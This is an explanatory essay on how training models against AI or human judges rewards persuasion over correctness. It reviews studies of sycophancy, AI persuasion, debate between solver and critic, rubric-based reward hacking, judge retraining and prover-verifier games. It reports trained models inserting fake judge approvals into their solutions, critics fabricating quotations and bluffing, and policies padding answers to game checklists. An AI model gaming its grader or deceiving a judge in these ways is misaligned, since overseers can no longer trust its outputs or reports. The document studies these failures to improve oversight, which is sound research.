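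The checks before release had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and although some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so it was badly suited to detecting that approval no longer tracked quality. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with their gold-standard judge, which overrated the same outputs as the judge used in training.

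This episode is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a widely used model worse. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because people may have rated the model highly because it pleased them, without believing its answers were better. OpenAI did not report whether users accepted more false statements. It also changed several things at once and published no experiment isolating the effect of the new reward, so its account of the cause is an informed judgment.

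### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in a series of experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

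The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that it had lied or made things up.

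The models also persuaded people to donate money. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised average donations to Save the Children by 6.6 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

These results show what models can do when told to persuade, not what training selects. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to change people's minds using a strategy that earlier research had found effective, but didn't train them on the outcome. Participants gave opinions about public policy rather than checking whether work was correct. A model could be this persuasive on request and still report its failures plainly when a user asks it to make a booking.

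The results support one step of the selection argument, since current models can evidently write the persuasive text that training would have to reinforce. If raters favor text with more claims and can't tell which claims are false, a policy could raise its score by adding claims. A rater with three minutes couldn't check 37 of them. Nobody has yet tested this by training a policy on people's verdicts and measuring its accuracy against known answers.

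Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes the effect somewhat less worrying for politics but not for training, because raters judge an output right after reading it, when persuasion is strongest.

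## Giving the judge an opposing advocate

In debate training, one model writes an answer, a second argues that the answer is wrong, and an AI judge reads both before giving its verdict. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. The hope is that a judge too weak to assess a strong model's work can still follow an argument about it between two strong models.

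### Why an opponent might help

Debate depends on the premise that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. A wrong proof, for example, contains at least one faulty step. A critic that finds the step only has to point to it, and the judge can then check that step instead of the whole proof. The defender needs a convincing reply to every such objection.

The judge may reward the more persuasive side even if the other side is telling the truth. A critic can also invent a flaw in a correct proof. If the judge can't tell an invented flaw from a real one, the critic adds another persuasive argument without helping the judge assess the proof.

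The table shows the difference this makes, using invented numbers.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| With a critic that finds real errors | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| With a critic that is merely persuasive | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Both critics make the judge stricter. But training compares outputs with one another, so it depends on the last column, which the merely persuasive critic doesn't change.

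Jury research gives some support to the hope that an opposing advocate helps the judge. Jurors are less confident in a story when they have a coherent alternative. In one experiment, the defence's promise of an alibi witness stopped helping its case once the prosecutor pointed out that the witness had never appeared. But that prosecutor was telling the truth, so the experiment provides little evidence about opponents who bluff.

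### Early results

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to argue for. Debate helped the judge, though this may be partly because the debaters passed on evidence from the hidden text. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

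*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. Debate did better on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. This is a weak baseline, because the consultant often has to argue for a wrong answer.

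*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) went further and trained the debaters. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not improve it. However, the judge did almost as well when two models argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. The judge seems to have benefited more from hearing both cases than from hearing either side refute the other.

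These studies tested whether debate helps a judge reach the right verdict, but not whether training a model on those verdicts improves its answers.

### A policy that argues with itself

Kenton and colleagues tested this in the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment. In the version without an opponent, the policy began to lose accuracy while its reward kept rising. In the debate version, a single policy plays both roles. As the solver, it writes a solution to a mathematics problem. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues against it. In each role, it can reason privately, without the judge or the other player seeing.

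The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of them. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was grading a stronger one for most of the training.

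If r is the share of the judge's eight votes that go to the solver, then

solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

With six favourable votes out of eight, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. About half of each training batch taught the policy to solve, and the rest taught it to criticise.

After training, developers would keep only the solver's first response. The critic exists to make the reward more accurate, and users would never see its arguments.

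### Three measures of progress

Kenton and colleagues tracked the reward, the accuracy of the solver's answers, and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They measured all three on problems held back from training. For the last they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

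TP and FP count the correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct answers that it rejects. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.62. If the policy then learns to advocate for its answers and the judge accepts 57 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.23, even though the judge accepts more of the correct answers.

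Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and the reward rose less. The table shows the highest accuracy the policy reached under each kind of reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

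Training on the known answers shows roughly how much better the policy could have become with a perfect judge. Kenton and colleagues calculate how much of that lost ground debate recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% figure reflects a difference of only 2.1 points, and it is imprecise. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, the same formula would give 23%. The known-answer figure comes from a single training run, while the judge alone had three runs and debate had four. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent.

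More importantly, accuracy under the judge alone declined after its peak, while accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. With a critic, a developer who couldn't identify the peak would have lost little accuracy by training past it.

Debate was slower, however. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two roles, and only half of each batch improved the solver.

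### What the solver learned without an opponent

When no critic was present, the solver began adding fake comments from the judge or from a satisfied critic to its solutions. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained them, and by 60%, almost all did. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

At the same time, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the solver's steps. Since the judge received no training, the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. This is close to the effect expected from anchoring, though it developed during the solver's training, and the fake comments may have contributed as much as the stated answer.

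One problem from late in training shows how this worked. A boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the letters that remain? The solver reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, which add up to 704 across the 128 cases. The judge went through the solver's argument step by step, never questioned the assumption, and accepted 128.

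The fake comments resemble part of what Liu and colleagues' Llama policy learned, which was to make its own words look like someone else's. So policies learned to obscure the source of their text in two experiments with different models, tasks and judges. In both, the learned behavior is only partly advocacy.

With a critic present, the solver did not develop these behaviours, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge went back to checking solutions step by step. In one case, the solver's answer relied on a value that the variables could never take. The critic explained this in a few sentences, and the judge verified the point and rejected the answer.

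### What the critic learned

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped. Others were nitpicks about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to rule against the solver. The researchers had hoped the critics would act like a determined defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case for a client whether or not the client is guilty. The solver is the prosecutor in this comparison and carries the burden of proof. It must write a solution that survives any attack, while the critic can tailor its attack after seeing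 the solution.

The researchers don't regard a lying critic as a failure in itself, since developers discard the critic's arguments. But the solver and the critic are the same model, so a habit of bluffing learned in one role could carry over to the other. The solver's first responses showed no sign of this in mathematics. The researchers did not test how the trained model behaved on other tasks.

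Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. In most of the runs, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and to report only errors that changed the answer. In one variant, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. By the end of training, both critics behaved the same way, because they were rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution.

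The reward also overrode instructions to deceive. When the researchers told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, it gradually learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, both with and without a critic. This is a mild test, because a model that deceives because it was told to is easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

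### Why critiques needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case. Accuracy then collapsed, probably because when the critic nearly always wins, correct and wrong solutions earn the same low reward, so training can no longer favour the correct ones.

Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked about equally well, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. They now think the critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

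The 150-word limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error, especially to a judge that could not have found the error itself. The limit also restricts how much space the critic has to bluff but doesn't remove the incentive. Nobody has shown that it would restrain a more persuasive model enough, or leave enough room to critique a longer task.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

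The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic began making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these fabrications.

Letting the solver reply to the critic helped. With this judge, the MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could reply. With a reply, accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved without one. The solver also began writing in capital letters and making accusations, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. With the stronger judge, adding a reply made no difference.

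### Is the truth easier to argue?

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate's premise more directly by keeping the solver fixed and training only the critic, this time using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

A critic that could learn to recognise the truth still had trouble getting the judge to accept it. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the judge may rarely have changed its first verdict. Either way, this is evidence against a simple version of the premise, in which a true argument wins because it is true. It doesn't refute the premise, because this critic also had to defend correct solutions, and defending a whole solution may be harder than pointing to one mistake.

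Another result from the same study bears on the selection argument's assumption that persuasion is often easier to learn than quality. When the policy trained on known answers, its reward was much higher on problems it had practised than on new ones, but this gap was small when it trained on the judge's verdicts. The difference between the two methods grew when the policy trained on only a fifth of the problems. What the policy learned from the judge therefore carried over more easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge makes the same exploitable errors on all sorts of questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question.

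### Cheaper remedies that failed

Two simpler changes without a critic did worse than the ordinary judge. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The policy learned to exploit this judge even faster because the judge's preferences depended on things besides correctness, even though a correct solution might have made the flaws in a wrong one more obvious. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the solver's reasoning.

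Debates that allowed a draw did no better than having no critic, and neither did debates with an untrained critic. The researchers conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. These were preliminary runs, and other research suggests the opposite.

### Critics that beat the judge without ruining the solver

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment from the same year, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solver, then attacked in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

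A judge that rejects almost everything can still be useful for training, which is how accuracy could rise while the judge got worse. If it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the solver still gets more reward for being right. That incentive disappears when the judge accepts both at the same rate, which may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

The two experiments differ in other ways too. In the earlier comparison, the policy had nearly mastered its easier set of problems before training, so the researchers limited how long it could reason to leave room for improvement. Some of its gains may have come from learning to work within that limit. The earlier comparison also used a main judge much weaker than the policy, and its published results come from a single run of each version. In both experiments, critics learned to exploit the judge unless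 something prevented it.

### When a fixed judge benefits from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied, without any training, when a critic makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic read the solution, decided whether it was right, and argued for that conclusion, so it could support the solution or oppose it. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its own answer with no critic.

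They scored judges by macro-F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and weights performance on correct and wrong answers equally. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves rather than relying on what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the answer, without → with a critic |
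|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. For the three pairs that benefited, the critic reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points without making it reject many more correct answers, which is what training needs.

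In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less after reading a critic's objection, and tended to summarise it as if it were evidence. A stated answer had a similar effect on Zhou's judges until they had to commit to an answer of their own.

The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. In the paper, Elasky and colleagues say that the critic's advantage over the judge predicts success, but the judge's raw ability doesn't. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they say instead that the judge must be above some threshold of capability. Under both explanations, the same three pairs should succeed, so we can't tell from these results which is right.

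### Choosing the best of many arguments

The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do, in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026). For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew several solutions at random and kept the one the judge scored highest. If there are N solutions ranked from worst to best, and the solver draws n of them with replacement, then

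chance of keeping the solution ranked i = (i ÷ N)ⁿ − ((i − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

If the solver draws 10 times from 50 equally likely solutions and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single draw. More draws therefore increase the pressure to please the judge. The critic can likewise keep the critique that lowers the judge's score the most.

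Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems while the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reversed this. Selection improved accuracy on logic puzzles by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on both tasks, but lowered it on formal proofs.

However, choosing the strongest critiques hardly helped overall, as ordinary critiques from an untrained critic worked about as well. Stronger critiques did help on half of the ten programming problems, where the critic could find an input that made the program fail. On a problem where no critic found such an input, choosing the most damaging critique lowered accuracy. This is good evidence for a modest form of debate's premise, that a critic helps when it can produce something the judge can check.

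### Why the results differ

Arcadia Alignment and Elasky and colleagues got good results from untrained critics, while Kenton and colleagues found that such critics were no better than having no critic. The difference may come from how long the solver was optimised. An untrained critic always misses the same kinds of error. A solver has little chance to exploit this when it only picks from 50 ready-made solutions, but over a long training run it can learn which errors the critic misses. A trick found in training can also spread to every question, as the fake comments did in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, which can't happen with selection. The critics may also have differed in quality, so a direct comparison would need the same untrained critic in both settings.

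The studies also differ on whether replies help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, further exchanges changed at most 6% of the verdicts for the pairs that benefited from debate. Their critics were not rewarded for attacking correct answers, so the solver had few false accusations to answer. Kenton and colleagues' critics had learned to make false accusations, and a reply helped when the judge was too weak to recognize them as false. This suggests that allowing replies matters mainly once training has made the critic dishonest, so tests without training would not show the benefit.

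### Tasks without a right answer

Every experiment since 2024 described here used mathematics, programs, proofs or puzzles, so that researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. Debate is supposed to help most with tasks that have no such check, but nobody in these studies used debate to train a model on such a task.

Such tasks could be harder for debate. A critic can show that a program fails by giving an input that breaks it, and the judge can work through that input. A critic of an essay on why cities plant trees can always complain that it left something out, and the complaint will usually be true. The judge then has to decide how much the omission matters, and emphasis and confidence are most likely to sway it on that kind of question. But a critic could still point out a false statistic or a contradiction between two paragraphs, which a judge can check.

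Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress on open-ended tasks with a stronger judge that is not used in training. Liu and colleagues used a gold-standard judge this way, and their policy learned to deceive it too. A better test might be to insert known errors into essays or reports, then see whether debate makes the judge more likely to notice them and the trained solver less likely to make similar ones.

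## Rules, checklists and training for the judge

Courts limit persuasion through the trial judge as well as the opposing lawyer. The trial judge tells jurors what law to apply, keeps some evidence from them, and sets a burden of proof that one side has to meet. Developers can do similar things with an AI judge, and they can also retrain it, which a court can't do with a jury.

### How well jurors follow instructions

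Jurors do badly when tested on the trial judge's instructions. *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) lists earlier studies in which people typically got 30% to 65% of the answers right. In one survey, real jurors who had received an instruction on a legal point rarely understood that point better than jurors who hadn't.

Diamond, Murphy and Rose then studied the deliberations of 50 real civil juries and reached a more favorable conclusion. The juries paid a good deal of attention to their instructions and came to understand most of the law reasonably well. Legal jargon was not the main cause of their mistakes.

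The form of an instruction also matters. According to Scottish Legal News' *Can courts improve how they communicate with jurors in criminal trials?*, jurors remember directions better when they have them in writing. Plain language and "routes to verdict", which lead jurors through the decision in a structured way, seem to help understanding most. *Effects of Judicial Instructions and Juror Characteristics on Interpretations of Beyond Reasonable Doubt* (Mueller-Johnson, Dhami and Lundrigan, 2023) notes past research finding that people interpret "beyond reasonable doubt" differently depending on how the trial judge defines it.

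### Evidence that jurors must ignore

Sometimes jurors hear something they shouldn't, such as a mention of the defendant's earlier conviction, and the trial judge tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not eliminate this effect. When a lawyer objected to evidence and the trial judge allowed it, the dispute gave the evidence more influence.

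Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007), summarising the analysis in *Criminological Highlights*, report that jurors complied better with instructions to disregard evidence when the trial judge called it unreliable or irrelevant than when the judge cited an unexplained technicality. Jurors seem reluctant to give up evidence that they think bears on the truth.

*Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) argues that instructions to disregard evidence probably work, though imperfectly. Many experiments compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who never heard the evidence. That comparison shows whether an instruction works perfectly, but not whether it works at all. Some experiments also used instructions that made little sense, and most left out deliberation, which seems to help because jurors remind one another to set the evidence aside. In a 1994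 study, an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared fully effective for jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who didn't.

Sklansky's argument is compatible with the meta-analysis, since an instruction can reduce an effect without removing it. Stronger measures may reduce it further. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) gave mock jurors a real reason to disregard the evidence, made them suspicious of it, and had them commit to ignoring it and write advice for future jurors. Together these steps lowered conviction rates below those of the comparison groups, including one that had never heard the evidence, so the jurors may have overcorrected.

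Some evidence is also harder to ignore. In experiments by Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors could set aside neutral evidence but not unusual evidence. A lawyer has to guess which evidence will be hard to ignore, but a policy can learn this through repeated training.

### Exclusion and the burden of proof for an AI judge

Warnings reduced the effect of persuasive text in some experiments but seldom removed it, so instructions to an AI judge have the same weakness as instructions to a jury. Excluding such text can work much better with an AI judge than with a jury, because a developer can delete it before the judge reads it, while a court can't make jurors forget what they heard. If the judge sees only a final answer, the policy gains nothing by adding a persuasive explanation.

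If the developer deletes part of a response before the judge reads it, advocacy in that part earns no reward. This works for mathematics, where the judge can compare a short answer with a known or independently derived one, but not for an essay on why cities plant trees, where the text that might persuade the judge is also the work it has to assess.

A stricter burden of proof is less promising. GRPO compares each output's score with the average of its group, so subtracting two points from every score leaves the advantages unchanged. Strictness helps only if it lowers the scores of unsupported outputs more than those of sound ones. Even then, a policy can shift its advocacy to making its outputs look better supported.

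### Checklists for medicine and science

A checklist, or rubric, divides the verdict into small questions, much as a route to verdict does. For the essay on trees, one item might ask whether it names two benefits and a cost. The judge marks each item as satisfied or not, and

reward = weight of the satisfied items ÷ weight of all items

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested what a policy learns from such a reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own checklist. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

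A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the gold-standard judge and applied the same checklists to the policies' answers on test questions. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, though they could still miss the same flaws as the training judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate what training taught the policy from what it could already do. Every 25 steps, they looked only at items that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied, and calculated

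exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Field and training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

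With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Part of the rise in the exploitation rate could have happened without the policy learning to exploit the judge, because once a policy has satisfied the easy items, any new credit is more likely to be a mistake. But the rate didn't rise under the strong judge, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

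On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians, the policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained on the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much as the small one. Each setup had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

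### The errors that policies exploited

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the item asked for several things and the judge credited an output that supplied only some of them. For example, an essay that named two benefits of trees but no cost might pass the item above. In 35%, the judge credited something the output never stated. If an essay called shady streets pleasant in July, the judge might infer the claim that trees lower temperatures. In the remaining 29%, the output covered the right topic without making the required point.

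The second kind resembles what jurors do when they fill a gap in the testimony with an event that fits the story. Separate items should make this less likely, but the judge graded the whole checklist in one pass, so a good impression from one part of the output could still have affected other items. The result shows that a judge using a checklist can still give unearned credit. It doesn't test the prediction that a complete account helps a policy less when the judge scores item by item, because the researchers did not compare checklists with a single overall score.

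The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. So the policies produced more of the text that both judges already tended to over-credit, rather than discovering new kinds of tricks. That text counts as advocacy when it gives the judge the impression that an item is covered. A stronger judge removes much of the reward for it, but each grading costs more.

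### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Paying three leading models to grade outputs throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a measure that uses only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the checklist and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they hide the checklist and calculate how probable the same policy finds those same answers:

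gap = average log-probability per token without the checklist − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the checklist that shaped them. A gap of −0.2 means that a typical token is about 18% less probable without the checklist. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers to ordinary questions become more like those it would give with the checklist.

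In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

This measure detects when a policy has stopped improving, but it doesn't identify the cause or remove the reward for advocacy. It also uses the checklist as the standard for good work, so it can't detect anything the checklist leaves out.

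### What the checklists left out

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model, both with and without the checklist. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. AI judges often favour longer answers, so that bias probably doesn't explain why they preferred the original model here.

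The likely cause is what the checklists rewarded. About 90% of their weight went to items that an answer could satisfy by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only about 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided a fault. Nobody can list every way a medical answer might mislead, though it is easy to list what one should mention. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind of item to 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

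These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain a policy with rebalanced checklists to confirm the cause. In a comparison across all four runs, overall quality fell less with the strong judge. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points, versus 2.26 with the weak judge, and in science by 0.31, versus 1.65. Still, even the best of the four policies lost to its starting point more often than it won.

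Neither HealthBench nor the self-internalization gap showed a problem, because both had the same omission as the checklist. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards things an answer contains, and the self-internalization gap kept closing until the end of training.

A complete checklist would remove the reward for padding, but an incomplete one shifts the policy's effort toward the items it includes. Several projects try to improve on a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in checklists before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, which should make it harder for the policy to tailor an answer to a particular item. But over many steps the average reward is still roughly the same as with the full list, and dropping items can't add one that the list lacks.

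Other developers update the checklist as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that draws new items from comparisons between outputs during training, because a list written in advance can miss faults that appear only later. They also cite a case where policies wrote long evaluations of their own work to impress the judge, and the developers added items against this. Such an item removes the reward for a known form of advocacy, but the policy can still learn another form that the list doesn't cover.

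### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

A developer can also correct the judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many AI judges approved trivial text containing no solution, even when they had the correct answer to compare it with. The researchers noticed this when the outputs of a model in training shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

To correct it, they took 20,000 questions, had a model write a solution to each, and kept only the opening sentence, which rarely contained any actual work. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples of graded answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the whole set. The table shows how often judges approved ten trivial texts across five sets of questions, none of which appeared in the added examples. Agreement with human graders is scored from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

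| Judge | Average false approvals | Highest rate for any text and question set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen, ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen, with the added fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |

Retraining nearly eliminated the problem without making the judge worse at its ordinary work. Most of the average improvement came from the ordinary examples, while the fragments mainly helped with the worst cases. Asking the untrained Qwen model to reason and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its false approvals from 12.6% to 40.4%.

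Hiding the question from the judge worked well on some of the same questions. When Zhao and colleagues showed a 72-billion-parameter judge only the response and the correct answer, its false approval rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On broader reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge often needs to see those questions to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

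These tests used fixed texts, so they don't show how well the retrained judge would perform against a policy that keeps learning. Trivial text is also easy to reject because it contains no argument. A persuasive wrong solution looks much more like good work, and a judge trained to reject it might start rejecting sound solutions too. Retraining removes the reward only for the tricks in its examples and others like them, so the developer has to find any other tricks and train the judge again.

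### Training the judge and the policy in turns

An earlier OpenAI project built that repetition into the method. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large policy and a much smaller judge on school mathematics with known answers. In each round, they first trained the judge to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions by the policies of all earlier rounds. Then they trained the policy in two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct solutions that convinced the judge, and in the "sneaky" role convincing solutions that were wrong. If s is how far a solution's score lies above the average for its group, then

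reward = +s if the solution is right or wrong as its role requires

reward = −s if it isn't

Any solution that scored no better than average got −1.

The sneaky policy gave the judge new examples of persuasive errors. Over the rounds, the policy needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the judge. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the judges with newly trained sneaky policies. Judges about a hundredth of the policy's size withstood every attack after the first round, for as long as the researchers kept trying. Judges a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds. A judge as large as the policy did not become more robust, perhaps because the policy could predict its mistakes too easily.

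The errors that still got through became subtler. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound but had a single flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People checking solutions under time pressure seemed to miss more of these later flaws, though that part of the study was a pilot with acknowledged design problems. So each round stopped rewarding cruder persuasion and began rewarding errors that are harder to see.

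### Work that a weaker reader can check

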